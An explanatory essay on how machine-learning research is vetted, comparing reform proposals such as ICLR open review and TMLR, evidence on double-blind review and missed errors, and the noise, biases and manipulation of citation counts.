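John Langford, who later chaired ICML's committee, recorded the main points of the 2009 discussion at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, in *Future Publication Models @ NIPS* (Langford, 2009). The participants' concerns conflicted. Several people said that overloaded reviewers were making decisions noisier. Hanna Wallach wanted to keep double-blind review because it protects unknown authors, while others didn't want anonymity to stop anyone from posting a paper online. Another worry was that universities would not recognise a system that looked too strange, which would hurt young researchers seeking permanent jobs.

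The suggestions included a year-round journal attached to the conference and a system in which reviewers judged only correctness, not novelty or interest. Yann LeCun wanted every paper to go on an open archive before anyone reviewed it. Langford combined several of these ideas into a plan with one change a year. Authors would first post every submission on arXiv. The conference would then open a year-round journal, publish citable reviews, and finally let different research communities each endorse papers. One participant objected to the first step, arguing that students need to be able to get a harsh review without a bad paper being permanently attached to their names. NeurIPS now permits preprints and publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it still has a yearly deadline.

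Dan Wallach proposed a more sweeping plan. Every computer science paper would go into one public archive, CSPub, and conferences and journals would label the papers they approved. Researchers could leave a rejected paper there, then improve and resubmit it if others started citing it, or drop it if nobody cared. When resubmitting, they could give the next committee the old reviews and an account of what they had changed. Wallach thought the hardest part would be getting started, because the many societies that publish computer science would never all switch at once and some would lose subscription income.

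The organisers of ECML PKDD, the main European machine-learning conference, made a smaller change for 2013, borrowed from the database conference VLDB, which already took all its papers through a journal. ECML PKDD kept its ordinary deadline and added a journal track with a deadline every two weeks. Each member of a board of senior researchers would review at most five papers, with four weeks for each review, and authors would have a decision in six to eight weeks. Reviewers could accept a paper for the journal, accept it for the proceedings while asking for changes, invite a revision or reject it. Revised papers went back to the same reviewers. Authors could submit papers of any length, but Blockeel and colleagues offered the quick review only for papers of up to 20 pages, because they thought it unreasonable to demand a good, quick review of a long paper.

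Bengio's 2020 proposal was similar but covered the whole field. Authors would send papers to a fast journal first. The committees of NeurIPS, ICML and other conferences would then choose their favourites from the papers the journal had accepted. Since results now spread quickly through arXiv instead, the chosen papers could be a year or two old and only just gaining influence.

Barak preferred the opposite order, in which a conference chooses papers first and a journal then referees them. He thought that conferences are better at picking out papers of broad interest and that journals are better at checking and polishing them. His order reserves the most careful reading for papers that somebody already finds interesting. Bengio's order takes more work, because referees must check every paper thoroughly, but it would let committees judge a paper's importance by looking at what other researchers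 had done with it since it came out, which they can't do now.

### What people have tried

The best-known revolt in machine-learning publishing was about the price of a journal, not about conferences. In 2001 forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning* resigned because access was $1,050 a year for an institution and $120 for an individual. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. Leslie Kaelbling had already founded a free alternative, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), in 2000. Schölkopf (2021), in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, recalls that she asked him to be one of its first editors.

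Cost was evidently not the main reason authors avoided journals, since most still preferred conferences after JMLR made journal papers free. Lee found that JMLR received 764 submissions in 2013, while NeurIPS received more than twice as many in 2014. She also met young researchers who had never heard of JMLR.

LeCun and Bengio founded ICLR in 2012, partly to try a more open kind of review. Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student who had one paper accepted and one rejected in 2016, described that year's process in *The ICLR Experiment*, published on KDnuggets. Authors posted their papers on arXiv on the day they submitted them. Anonymous reviewers published their reviews and scores, anyone could comment under their own name, and authors had almost three months to respond and improve their drafts. LeCun hoped the extra time would save papers from rejection over a missing citation or a fixable error.

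Lipton thought the reviews were good, and he valued being able to read nearly 900 of them. Before he submitted to ICLR he had read at most 20, although he was in the third year of his doctorate. Several papers that ICLR rejected became influential anyway, because everyone could read them. The public comments were disappointing. Most papers received none, and researchers were reluctant to criticise colleagues under their own names. Lipton declined several requests to comment on other people's papers, and he worried that such comments would give authors a reason to campaign for acceptance.

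Other organisers have tried to do away with the submission deadline. On 29 October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on learning by trial and error, began taking submissions all year. Papers it accepts by a set date, probably in May, go to the next conference. Its editors hope to match papers with specialists instead of whoever is available, and aim to decide within eight weeks. They warn authors not to count on this timing if everyone submits just before the cut-off, so some of the old rush may return. Spreading out the work also does not guarantee enough reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for language research, received about 17,000 submissions in its May 2026 round, and its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) caps the number it will review from October.

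The most developed alternative is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in 2022 as a year-round journal for papers of conference length. Its founders emphasised "technical correctness over subjective significance". According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the most important question is whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. The other question is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, a much lower standard than importance to the field.

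TMLR has shown that a journal can be about as quick as a conference. Its median time to a decision on a standard paper in 2024 was 97 days, compared with 126 at NeurIPS, according to *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). JMLR took more than 200 days in 2021, although its papers are often much longer. But Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, found that 82.5% of 4,865 TMLR papers waited longer than the intended five weeks between the third review and the decision. The journal rejected papers with slow decisions about as often as those with quick ones, so the extra weeks were probably just delay.

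TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that it fully reviewed in 2024, and published more than 900 that year. Readers can therefore infer from acceptance that a paper is probably sound, but not whether it is worth reading before the other 900. Conferences have begun to help readers choose. ICLR used recommendations from TMLR's reviewers and editors to invite 75 of the journal's papers to its 2025 meeting, in addition to those already chosen for a TMLR award. In October 2025, TMLR joined a shared track for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS invited to its 2026 meeting, 64 came from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. This is close to what Bengio proposed, but NeurIPS invited only one journal paper for every 90 papers that it accepted in the usual way.

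TMLR is also retreating a little from its original principle. The editors used to ask that a paper be more interesting than a typical class project, but AI can now do much of the work in such a project. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) sets out new rules for January 2027, under which papers must be "much more ambitious" than those of a year or two ago. If a few generic prompts to an AI agent could have produced the research, the editors will treat it as a class project, even if every claim is correct. Reviewers will again have to make some of the subjective judgements that TMLR's founders had tried to spare them, although they will be judging ambition rather than importance.

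## The case for expert review before publication

Most critics of conferences still wanted experts to read papers before publication. One reason is that reviewers agree to read the whole paper, while someone who cites it may have read only the abstract or another paper's one-line description of it. Many papers receive only a few citations, so reviewers may be a large share of the people who ever study an ordinary paper closely.

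Reviewers can also judge a paper before it has any other readers. A doctoral student applying for jobs cannot wait three years for citations to her last paper. If she works at a little-known university, the citations may never come, because she competes for attention with famous laboratories and people with large social media followings. Readers browsing arXiv see her name and affiliation first. A committee that reads every submission with the names removed gives her a chance to compete on the paper alone.

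Specialists also know what to check. Suppose a team reports that its method beats an older one by two points, but it spent weeks tuning the new method and left the old one on its default settings. An experienced reviewer will ask how much tuning each method got, and the authors can then run the missing experiment before publication. People outside the field can't make this check themselves. A hospital manager considering a diagnostic program, for example, can't rerun the experiments, and a citation count doesn't show whether the citing papers praised the work or attacked it.

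Researchers have tested two of these claims fairly directly: that review is fair to unknown authors and that it catches errors.

### Hiding authors' names

The best-known test of fairness in peer review took place at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had always shown reviewers the authors' names. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers into two groups of 121 and showed names and affiliations to only one group. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers were one review short.

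The two groups gave similar scores on average, but the reviewers who saw names favoured different papers. Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the ratings of reviewers who did not see names. They tested whether, among papers of equal estimated quality, an author's fame or employer changed the odds of a favourable score from a reviewer who saw them. The odds are the chance of a favourable score divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. The last column gives the percentages that the study's published coefficients imply for a paper of average quality.

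| Paper's authors | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a favourable score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the features below | 1 | 14% |
| At least one from a top-50 university | 1.58 | 20% |
| At least one famous author | 1.63 | 21% |
| At least one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 25% |
| At least one woman | 0.78 (not significant) | 11% |

The result for women became significant only when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with earlier studies, some of which were not experiments.

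Reviewers who saw authors' names bid more often to review papers from top universities and companies. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from which reviewers a paper got rather than from how seeing the names affected their judgment. The comparison also stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so nobody knows how many acceptance decisions seeing the names would have changed.

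Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) raised a more serious objection in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*. If papers from top companies really are better on average, an analyst has to subtract that advantage before checking whether the names affected the reviews. Tomkins and colleagues had only two anonymous opinions of each paper with which to measure quality, and the correlation between those opinions was 0.38. Such a noisy measure removes only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest looks like favouritism. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated unbiased reviewers and found that a test meant to give false alarms at most 5% of the time could give them half the time or more. They did not try to settle whether WSDM's reviewers were biased.

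An experiment in medicine avoids this problem because every reviewer judged the same manuscript. Tomkins and colleagues recount that an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers an invented study with two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 people who reviewed it, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. Famous names can evidently sway reviewers, though WSDM's figures may exaggerate how much.

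In machine learning, the effect seems smaller. ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, found that scores for the most prestigious third of authors fell after the change. Scores for everyone else did not rise significantly, and acceptance decisions hardly changed, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. The study compared two years and was not an experiment. A simpler analysis of the same data, which assumed that prestige had a steady effect across all authors, found no change.

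Hiding authors' names helps only if reviewers don't learn them some other way. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed reviewers at ICML and at an economics and computation conference in 2021. More than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

Two recent studies used preprints to look for the effect of such leaks. In *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues examined more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Papers from higher-ranked institutions got better scores whether or not a preprint existed, perhaps because they were better papers. But scores rose more steeply with rank when a preprint had been posted before review began. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions was at most 0.19 points wider for papers with these early preprints, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was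 not statistically significant when the researchers considered only the first author's institution.

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) compared ICLR papers that had an author from one of the top 25 computer science institutions with papers that had none. They looked at papers with scores close to the cut-off, where area chairs have the most freedom. At equal scores, the papers without such an author had an acceptance rate 3.4 percentage points lower if a preprint revealed who wrote them, but only 0.2 points lower if no preprint did. Authors choose whether to post preprints, so papers with and without them may differ in other ways.

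Area chairs might also be noticing real merit that the scores miss. Ibrahim and colleagues reasoned that if area chairs held papers from lesser-known institutions to a higher bar, the ones they accepted should later do better than other accepted papers. Instead, those papers collected fewer citations. This is weak evidence against a higher bar, because well-known institutions attract citations for reasons other than quality.

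Fairness is still a reasonably good argument for expert review before publication. Hiding names probably removes some of the advantage that famous authors have, though preprints restore part of it. Open publication also favors some papers over others. Rastogi and colleagues estimated that about 11% of potential readers had come across a given preprint from a top-ten institution outside the review process, compared with 7% for other preprints.

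### Errors that pass review

The evidence on how well reviewers catch errors is less favorable to peer review. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They sent out three papers with nine major and five minor errors planted in them. The average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3 of the major errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers.

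Several reviewers should catch more errors than one. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of spotting any given error, together they would spot about 70% of errors. But some errors are harder to see than others, so reviewers probably tend to miss the same ones.

Nobody seems to have run a trial of that size in machine learning, but Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, counted errors that remained after publication. They built a checker from the language model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. They told it to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million.

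The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. When Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of these reported mistakes themselves, they agreed with the checker on 263. The checker missed 40% of the mistakes they planted as a test, so the true average may be higher. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker flagged at least one that might affect a paper's results or mislead readers in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

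TMLR's figure is surprising because its founders told reviewers to concentrate on correctness. Mistakes became more common over time and the ICLR sample went back to 2018, which partly explains the figure. In 2025 alone, TMLR papers averaged 5.5 mistakes, between ICLR's 5.2 and NeurIPS's 5.9. Even so, asking reviewers to focus on correctness made no obvious difference. These counts don't show that review is useless, because Bianchi and colleagues did not count the errors that reviewers had already caught or check unreviewed preprints.

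Machine-learning researchers complained about errors in published papers long before anyone could count them by computer. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suspected that the field had grown faster than its supply of qualified reviewers. They described a series of published improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs. When other researchers tuned all the models equally well, an old design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Specialist reviewers are supposed to notice when a paper makes an unfair comparison between models that were not tuned equally well.

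Lipton and Steinhardt also thought that reviewers rewarded the appearance of rigour. Early in Lipton's doctorate, a more experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, included a theorem that an applied paper arguably didn't need, and other researchers later found that its proof was wrong.

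### The min-p paper

A recent case shows how much reviewers can miss, even when a paper gets special attention. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and a procedure called a sampler then picks one. Min-p is a sampler that discards any option much less likely than the most likely one. In a paper for ICLR 2025, Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produced both better and more varied text than the usual samplers. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission, and ICLR selected it for a talk.

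In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed data from the original min-p paper, in which people rated text from min-p and two older samplers. The paper had left out the ratings for one of the older samplers, a third of all the scores. It also claimed that min-p "consistently" scored higher than the other older sampler, based on one test that pooled every setting. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons and found a significant advantage for min-p in five. Only one remained significant after they corrected for the chance of false positives across the 12 tests.

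Schaeffer and colleagues also found that in one experiment Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for one rival and ten times as many as for the other. When they gave the samplers equal tuning on a set of mathematics problems, min-p's advantage mostly disappeared. These tests and a second set took about 6,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which no volunteer reviewer could be expected to do.

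Another of the paper's claims could be checked with a quick search. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that over 54,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, were using min-p, and that those projects had 1.1 million "stars", GitHub's version of likes. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of the leading language-model projects and got 453,000. Nguyen and colleagues explained that they had searched GitHub for "min-p", which turns up many unrelated results, and withdrew the figures. By then three of the four reviewers had praised min-p's adoption, and the area chair had cited that adoption when crediting the method with "extremely high impact".

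The critique focuses on settings meant to produce varied text. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may help when sampling is very random, though all the samplers produce worse text at those settings. They also say that new evidence could change their conclusions. These limits don't weaken the critique's case against the adoption figures.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, offer the min-p critique as an example of what conferences should publish. They also list other prominent papers that researchers have disputed, including two winners of ICML's outstanding paper award. Critics of the 2022 winner, a paper on protecting private data, found that its method did no better than a naive alternative. These examples don't establish how often review fails, but they show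 that flawed papers can pass even the extra scrutiny given to award candidates.

The big conferences have no editors who can retract a paper after acceptance or attach a correction to it. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where a large following may matter more than a good argument. Publishing a critique in a peer-reviewed journal may not help much either. One in the online journal *Distill* got 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

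Under the proposal, conferences would review critiques as they review other papers, but by different standards. A critique would have to address an influential paper's central claims with evidence that reviewers could check. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper.

One objection is that conferences already accept important critiques and have given some of them awards. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to a critique if they never cared about the original paper, or hostile if they have ties to its authors. They give more weight to the risk that a special track would attract petty attacks, or mistaken critiques that damage sound work. Their safeguards depend on careful reviewing, which is already scarce. But critiques would presumably be a small fraction of submissions, and reviewing them would direct experts'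 time to papers that people rely on.

Schaeffer and colleagues call review before publication a "time-tested process" and know of no more reliable way to vet so many papers in a few months. But they doubt that conferences can improve it much, because reviewers are unpaid and have only weeks to find flaws that may take far longer to prove.

### Sound papers and important papers

The case for expert review is strongest where reviewers have something specific to do, such as checking a proof or requesting an experiment. They can do this without knowing which papers will matter. They still miss a lot, but even one useful objection helps an author, and hiding authors' names helps reviewers judge the paper rather than the person who wrote it.

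Adam shows that a paper can be important even if one of its proofs is wrong. A reviewer who rejected it for that mistake would have been right about the theorem but would have turned away one of the field's standard tools. The min-p reviewers did try to judge importance, but they relied on a count of how many people were supposedly using the method. If experts fall back on popularity to judge importance, their verdict adds little to the popularity figures. One case can't establish that they usually do, and a fair test would compare reviewers' judgements with one another and with what later happened to the papers.

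## The case for citation counts, and what they fail to measure

People who prefer citation counts would rather wait to see who uses a paper than ask reviewers to predict its influence. An author who cites a paper was usually working on a related problem, had other papers to choose from, and made the choice in public. A successful paper's citation count combines the choices of hundreds of people, many of them specialists unknown to the area chair, while a conference decision depends on three or four opinions.

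Counting citations also takes little extra work, because researchers write reference lists anyway. Anyone can check a count by reading the citing papers, whereas outsiders can't read a committee's private discussions. Rejected papers can still collect citations, so a count can correct a committee's early mistake.

Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, take this argument further than most. They treat peer review as a way to predict later citations, which they admit is controversial, and suggest that conferences on language research publish more arXiv papers that have already been cited. Their suggestion makes sense only if citations measure something worth predicting.

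### Chance and bias

Suppose someone could measure the same paper's importance again and again, with new reviewers or new citers each time. The results would vary by chance. Their variance is the average squared distance between each result and the average of all the results. That average might also be too high or too low, and its distance from the truth is the bias. Together they determine the overall error:

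mean squared error = bias² + variance

Averaging the opinions of more independent judges reduces the variance, but not any bias they share. Suppose three unbiased reviewers score a paper, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 points. The variance of their average is 2²/3, or about 1.33. Now suppose a citation is a less accurate guide than a review, with a typical error of 4 points, but the paper has 100 of them. The variance of their average is 4²/100, or 0.16. The citations are then more accurate than the reviews unless the citers share a large enough bias.

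| Judges | Shared bias | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reviewers | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 100 citers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 100 citers | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.16 | 2.41 |
| 10,000 citers | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.002 | 2.25 |

These figures are invented, and a real citation is a yes-or-no choice rather than a score. But they show why the number of judges alone can't settle which method is better. The 100 citers do better than the three reviewers only if the citers' shared bias is below about 1.1 points. If it is well above that, even 10,000 citers do worse. Real reviewers also share biases, such as a preference for polished papers, and adding more reviewers would not remove them.

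Biases in citation counts do harm when they favour some papers over others. A bias that raised every paper's count by the same proportion wouldn't matter, because readers only need to know which papers are better.

### Small counts and large counts

The simplest model of a citation count assumes that citations arrive independently. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its expected value. If a paper's expected count is 4, the standard deviation is 2, which is half the expected count. At an expected count of 400, the standard deviation is 20, or a twentieth of the expected count.

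If two papers have expected citation counts of 4 and 8, and their actual counts follow Poisson distributions, the weaker paper gets more citations than the stronger one about 9% of the time and ties with it another 6%. Ranking them by citations would therefore fail to put the stronger paper first about 15% of the time. If the expected counts are 40 and 80, this happens only about once in 8,000 times.

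In the sample of ICML submissions from 2023, half the papers had about 4 citations or fewer after 16 months. So even under this favourable model, small differences in citations between ordinary papers mean little, though large differences between well-known papers mean a good deal.

Real counts are less reliable than the model implies because researchers don't choose their references independently. Suppose that for every researcher who finds a paper and decides to cite it, nine others copy the reference without looking into it. Expected counts of 40 and 80 then come from only 4 and 8 independent decisions, and the weaker paper again ties or wins about 15% of the time. Fame can have a similar effect, since one recommendation from a researcher with a large following may lead to dozens of citations.

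Church and colleagues point out that citation counts vary far more than they would under a Poisson process. Among about 760,000 mostly biomedical papers from 2016 that had at least one citation a year after publication, the average number of citations in the fourth year was 6.8 and the standard deviation was 19.8. A Poisson distribution with that average has a standard deviation of 2.6. Some of the extra spread must come from real differences between papers, so its size doesn't show how much is due to luck.

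### Objections to counting citations

The most obvious bias comes from the size of a subfield. Crowded areas produce more papers, all of which need references, so an average paper on language models may collect more citations than an excellent one on learning theory. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) warns that a topic's popularity can affect counts at ICLR and NeurIPS regardless of the quality of the work. Higher counts in a crowded area are partly justified, because a result there can help more people. But people also join an area because it is fashionable or because companies are hiring, and the citations they add count just as much.

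Famous authors also attract citations because other researchers know their work and expect readers to recognise it. But many of them became famous by writing good papers, so their later papers may deserve the attention. A citation count alone can't distinguish citations due to an author's fame from those due to a paper's quality.

A third complaint is that the most-cited papers often contain no new idea. Church and colleagues observe that datasets, tools, surveys and textbooks get the most citations because they help other people make progress, and that the most-cited paper on a topic is "rarely the first, last or best". Technical reports on free language models such as Qwen and Llama are among the most cited works in AI, and many researchers presumably cite them only to identify the model they used in an experiment.

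A dataset that a thousand projects rely on is important, even if building it took more patience than originality, so it deserves a high citation count. High counts for surveys are harder to defend, because an author who cites one survey instead of the five papers it summarises gives the survey credit for other people's discoveries.

Some good papers are recognised late. Researchers who study citations call them "sleeping beauties", and Church and colleagues describe them as unusual. But a paper can be counted as a sleeping beauty only after it is recognised, so the count leaves out good work that is still overlooked. Supporters of citation counts can fairly say that a paper's count can rise years later, whereas no conference goes back to accept a paper it rejected ten years ago. The paper's author may have left research by then.

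People also cite papers to attack them. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, mention the fraudulent study linking the MMR vaccine to autism and the paper announcing cold fusion. Both were cited many times and changed what other scientists worked on, so their citation counts were a reasonable sign of influence, but anyone who took those counts as a sign of sound work would be badly misled.

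Finally, a company that builds a method into its products may never write a paper about it, so the method's most valuable use can go uncited. Reviewers can't see this use either, especially before it happens. Downloads and GitHub stars might partly make up for the missing citations, but the min-p case showed that such figures can be badly wrong.

### Gaming the count

These biases would exist even if nobody cared about citation counts. Because universities do care, the counts are also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it.

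The easiest way for researchers to raise their citation counts is to cite themselves. Groups of researchers can also agree to cite one another, and editors can hint that a paper is more likely to be accepted if it cites their journal. Such manipulation is hard to prove because honest researchers also build on their own and their friends' work. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate, from a study of more than 20,000 biomedical authors, that up to 16% may have manipulated reference lists to some degree.

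Buying citations is less ambiguous. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) first emailed over 30,000 academics at ten leading universities to ask how they judged candidates for jobs and promotion. Only 574 replied. Most of them said they considered citations, and over 60% of those who did took their figures from Google Scholar.

The team then invented a researcher at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news that cited only the invented researcher's work. arXiv requires an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from an existing user, which kept the impostor out, but three other preprint sites accepted the papers. Google Scholar soon credited the impostor with 380 citations and ranked them 36th among researchers on fake news. One of those sites deleted the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting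 their citations.

While studying suspicious profiles, Ibrahim and colleagues found a company that sold citations and paid it $300 for 50 citations for their impostor. All 50 came from five papers. Four of these appeared consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, and two of the five never mentioned any of their listed references in the text. Other authors had apparently bought citations in the same papers.

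The team also searched about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and found 114 authors with highly irregular records. One scientist had received 2,025 citations in a single year, 45 from each of 45 papers. Because the team looked for sudden jumps, it would have missed anyone who bought citations gradually, so 114 is not an estimate of how many people cheat.

These tricks raise an author's total much more easily than the count of any one paper. A paper can cite 45 works by the same person, but it adds only one citation to each. The 50 bought citations came from five papers, so none of the impostor's works can have gained more than five. Bought citations are therefore a smaller problem for someone using counts to find important papers than for a hiring committee that looks at totals.

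But fake papers can inflate a single paper's citation count. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how three researchers found a reworded copy of their arXiv preprint under the names of six nonexistent authors. The copy cited many irrelevant papers, including a 2025 conference paper with 91 citations. Grischa Liebel, one of the three researchers, found that all but four of those citations came from preprint servers. That paper's author denied involvement and said he had asked the servers to remove the fakes. Nobody has established who uploaded them, and Liebel pointed out that someone could use the same method to frame a colleague for cheating.

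Erdoğan and colleagues found similar fakes on a larger scale. They collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a social network for scientists, and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author got 224 of their 436 citations from these groups. Erdoğan and colleagues caution that appearing in such a list doesn't prove that an author paid for the citation, since the sellers may add innocent people's work as camouflage.

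Church and colleagues doubt that people who buy citations can succeed for long. A paper's citations usually continue from year to year, so a buyer would have to keep paying or leave an obvious spike. Ibrahim and colleagues found suspicious authors by looking for spikes, which supports this. But this method only works if someone checks, and Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign that Google had acted, almost a year after a cat named Larry became the most highly cited cat on Google Scholar.

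Language models have added another problem, because they sometimes invent references that authors fail to notice. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total, cited works that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* reports a lower but also rising rate, from one paper in 458 in 2025 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

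Invented references seldom benefit anybody, because the works they credit don't exist, and they are still too few to distort the counts of real papers much. They matter more because they show that some authors cite works they have never opened, and presumably those authors do the same with real papers. That weakens the best argument for citation counts, which is that each citation comes from someone who had a reason to use the work.

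### Adjusted counts

The usual remedy for differences between subfields is to compare a paper only with others from the same field and year. Thelwall and colleagues do this in two steps. They first replace each paper's count, c, with ln(1 + c), the natural logarithm of one more than the count. They then divide by the average for the field and year:

normalised score = ln(1 + c) ÷ average of ln(1 + c) for the field and year

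A paper with a score of 1 is cited as much as the average for its field. Suppose a paper on language models has 50 citations in an area where the average logarithm is 3.04, or a typical count of about 20. Its score is 3.93 ÷ 3.04, or 1.29. A paper on learning theory has 15 citations, but the average logarithm in its area is 1.79, or a typical count of about 5. Its score is 2.77 ÷ 1.79, or 1.55, so the theory paper now ranks higher.

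The result depends on how one defines the field. Thelwall and colleagues used a database that files the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* partly under arts and humanities. One of its papers there, "Grid-free compressive beamforming", has 99 citations, and papers like it raise the average against which actual humanities research is compared. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) avoided journal labels by using software to group papers into about 4,000 small fields based on which papers cite each other.

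Normalising also treats all fields as equally important, which finer boundaries can't fix. If thousands of researchers moved into language models because the discoveries there mattered more, dividing by the field's average removes a real difference in importance along with the bias. Normalised counts are good for finding the best papers within a subfield but don't help decide which subfield deserves attention.

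Semantic Scholar takes a different approach by counting "influential" citations. It uses software to try to distinguish citing papers that engage seriously with a work from those that only mention it in passing. This should reduce the effect of copied references and courtesy citations of famous researchers. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this count to measure the impact of 26,707 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR between 2023 and 2025, and found an average of only 2.07 influential citations per paper.

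Chance matters more when counts are this small. Under the Poisson model, a paper expected to receive 2 influential citations gets at least as many as a paper expected to receive 4 about 27% of the time. Influential citations probably contain less bias than ordinary ones but have more variance, so they are most useful for papers that already have many citations.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also built a system that searches for a list of criteria that predicts a paper's citations, then rewrites the text to score better on those criteria without changing the results. Human experts preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time, so readers may well benefit. But if better presentation brings more citations, authors can raise a paper's count without making its findings more important.

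The best defence against bought citations would be to count only those from sources that somebody has checked. Ibrahim and colleagues compared Google Scholar with Scopus, a database that covers only journals approved by a board. Scopus was missing 96% of the peak-year citations for five suspicious authors, but also 43% of those for similar authors with normal records. The loss for normal authors could be greater in machine learning, where so much of the discussion takes place in preprints. Counting only citations from reviewed papers would also make the count depend on peer review, which many supporters of citation counts hoped to do without.

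### Agreement with expert panels

The largest comparisons of citations with expert judgement come from Britain, where panels of academics grade university research every few years for the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The grades determine how about £2 billion of funding is distributed each year. In 2021, more than 1,000 experts rated papers for originality, significance and rigour, from one star to four ("world-leading").

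Thelwall and colleagues compared the provisional grades of 87,739 journal articles with their normalised citations. The correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 means perfect agreement) was positive in all 34 subject areas but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, and physics, biology and medicine were also near the top. Mathematics was at 0.35, engineering was generally in the middle, and the arts and humanities were at the bottom.

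Highly cited articles did not always receive high grades. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 most-cited articles in each subject and found no subject in which all 25 received four stars. In most subjects, the 25 articles' average grade was below 3.5.

The panels were also an imperfect standard. Two assessors graded each paper, and each assessor had on average about 370 pieces of work to grade in roughly a year, some of it outside their specialities. In 11 of the panels, assessors could look up citation figures when they disagreed, which may have slightly increased the agreement between grades and citations. On the other hand, universities submitted what they considered their best work, and half of the articles got three stars and a third got four. A strong correlation is harder to find when most of the grades are so close together.

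Cit
ations agree with peer review much more closely for whole departments than for single papers. Traag and Waltman compared the share of each department's papers that got four stars in the 2014 exercise with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, chemistry, public health and physics, where it reached 0.86. An official report on the same exercise had found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 for single papers. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) describes a similar pattern in an older result for music, with correlations of about 0.8 for departments and 0.46 for individual citation counts.

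The difference arises because chance errors cancel out in an average. One good paper may be unlucky and another lucky, but a department with 100 papers is unlikely to be lucky with all of them. Averaging does not remove a bias that affects all of a department's papers, as when the department specialises in a heavily cited subject or its name impresses both readers and panellists. Some of the agreement between panels and citations could even come from a bias they share.

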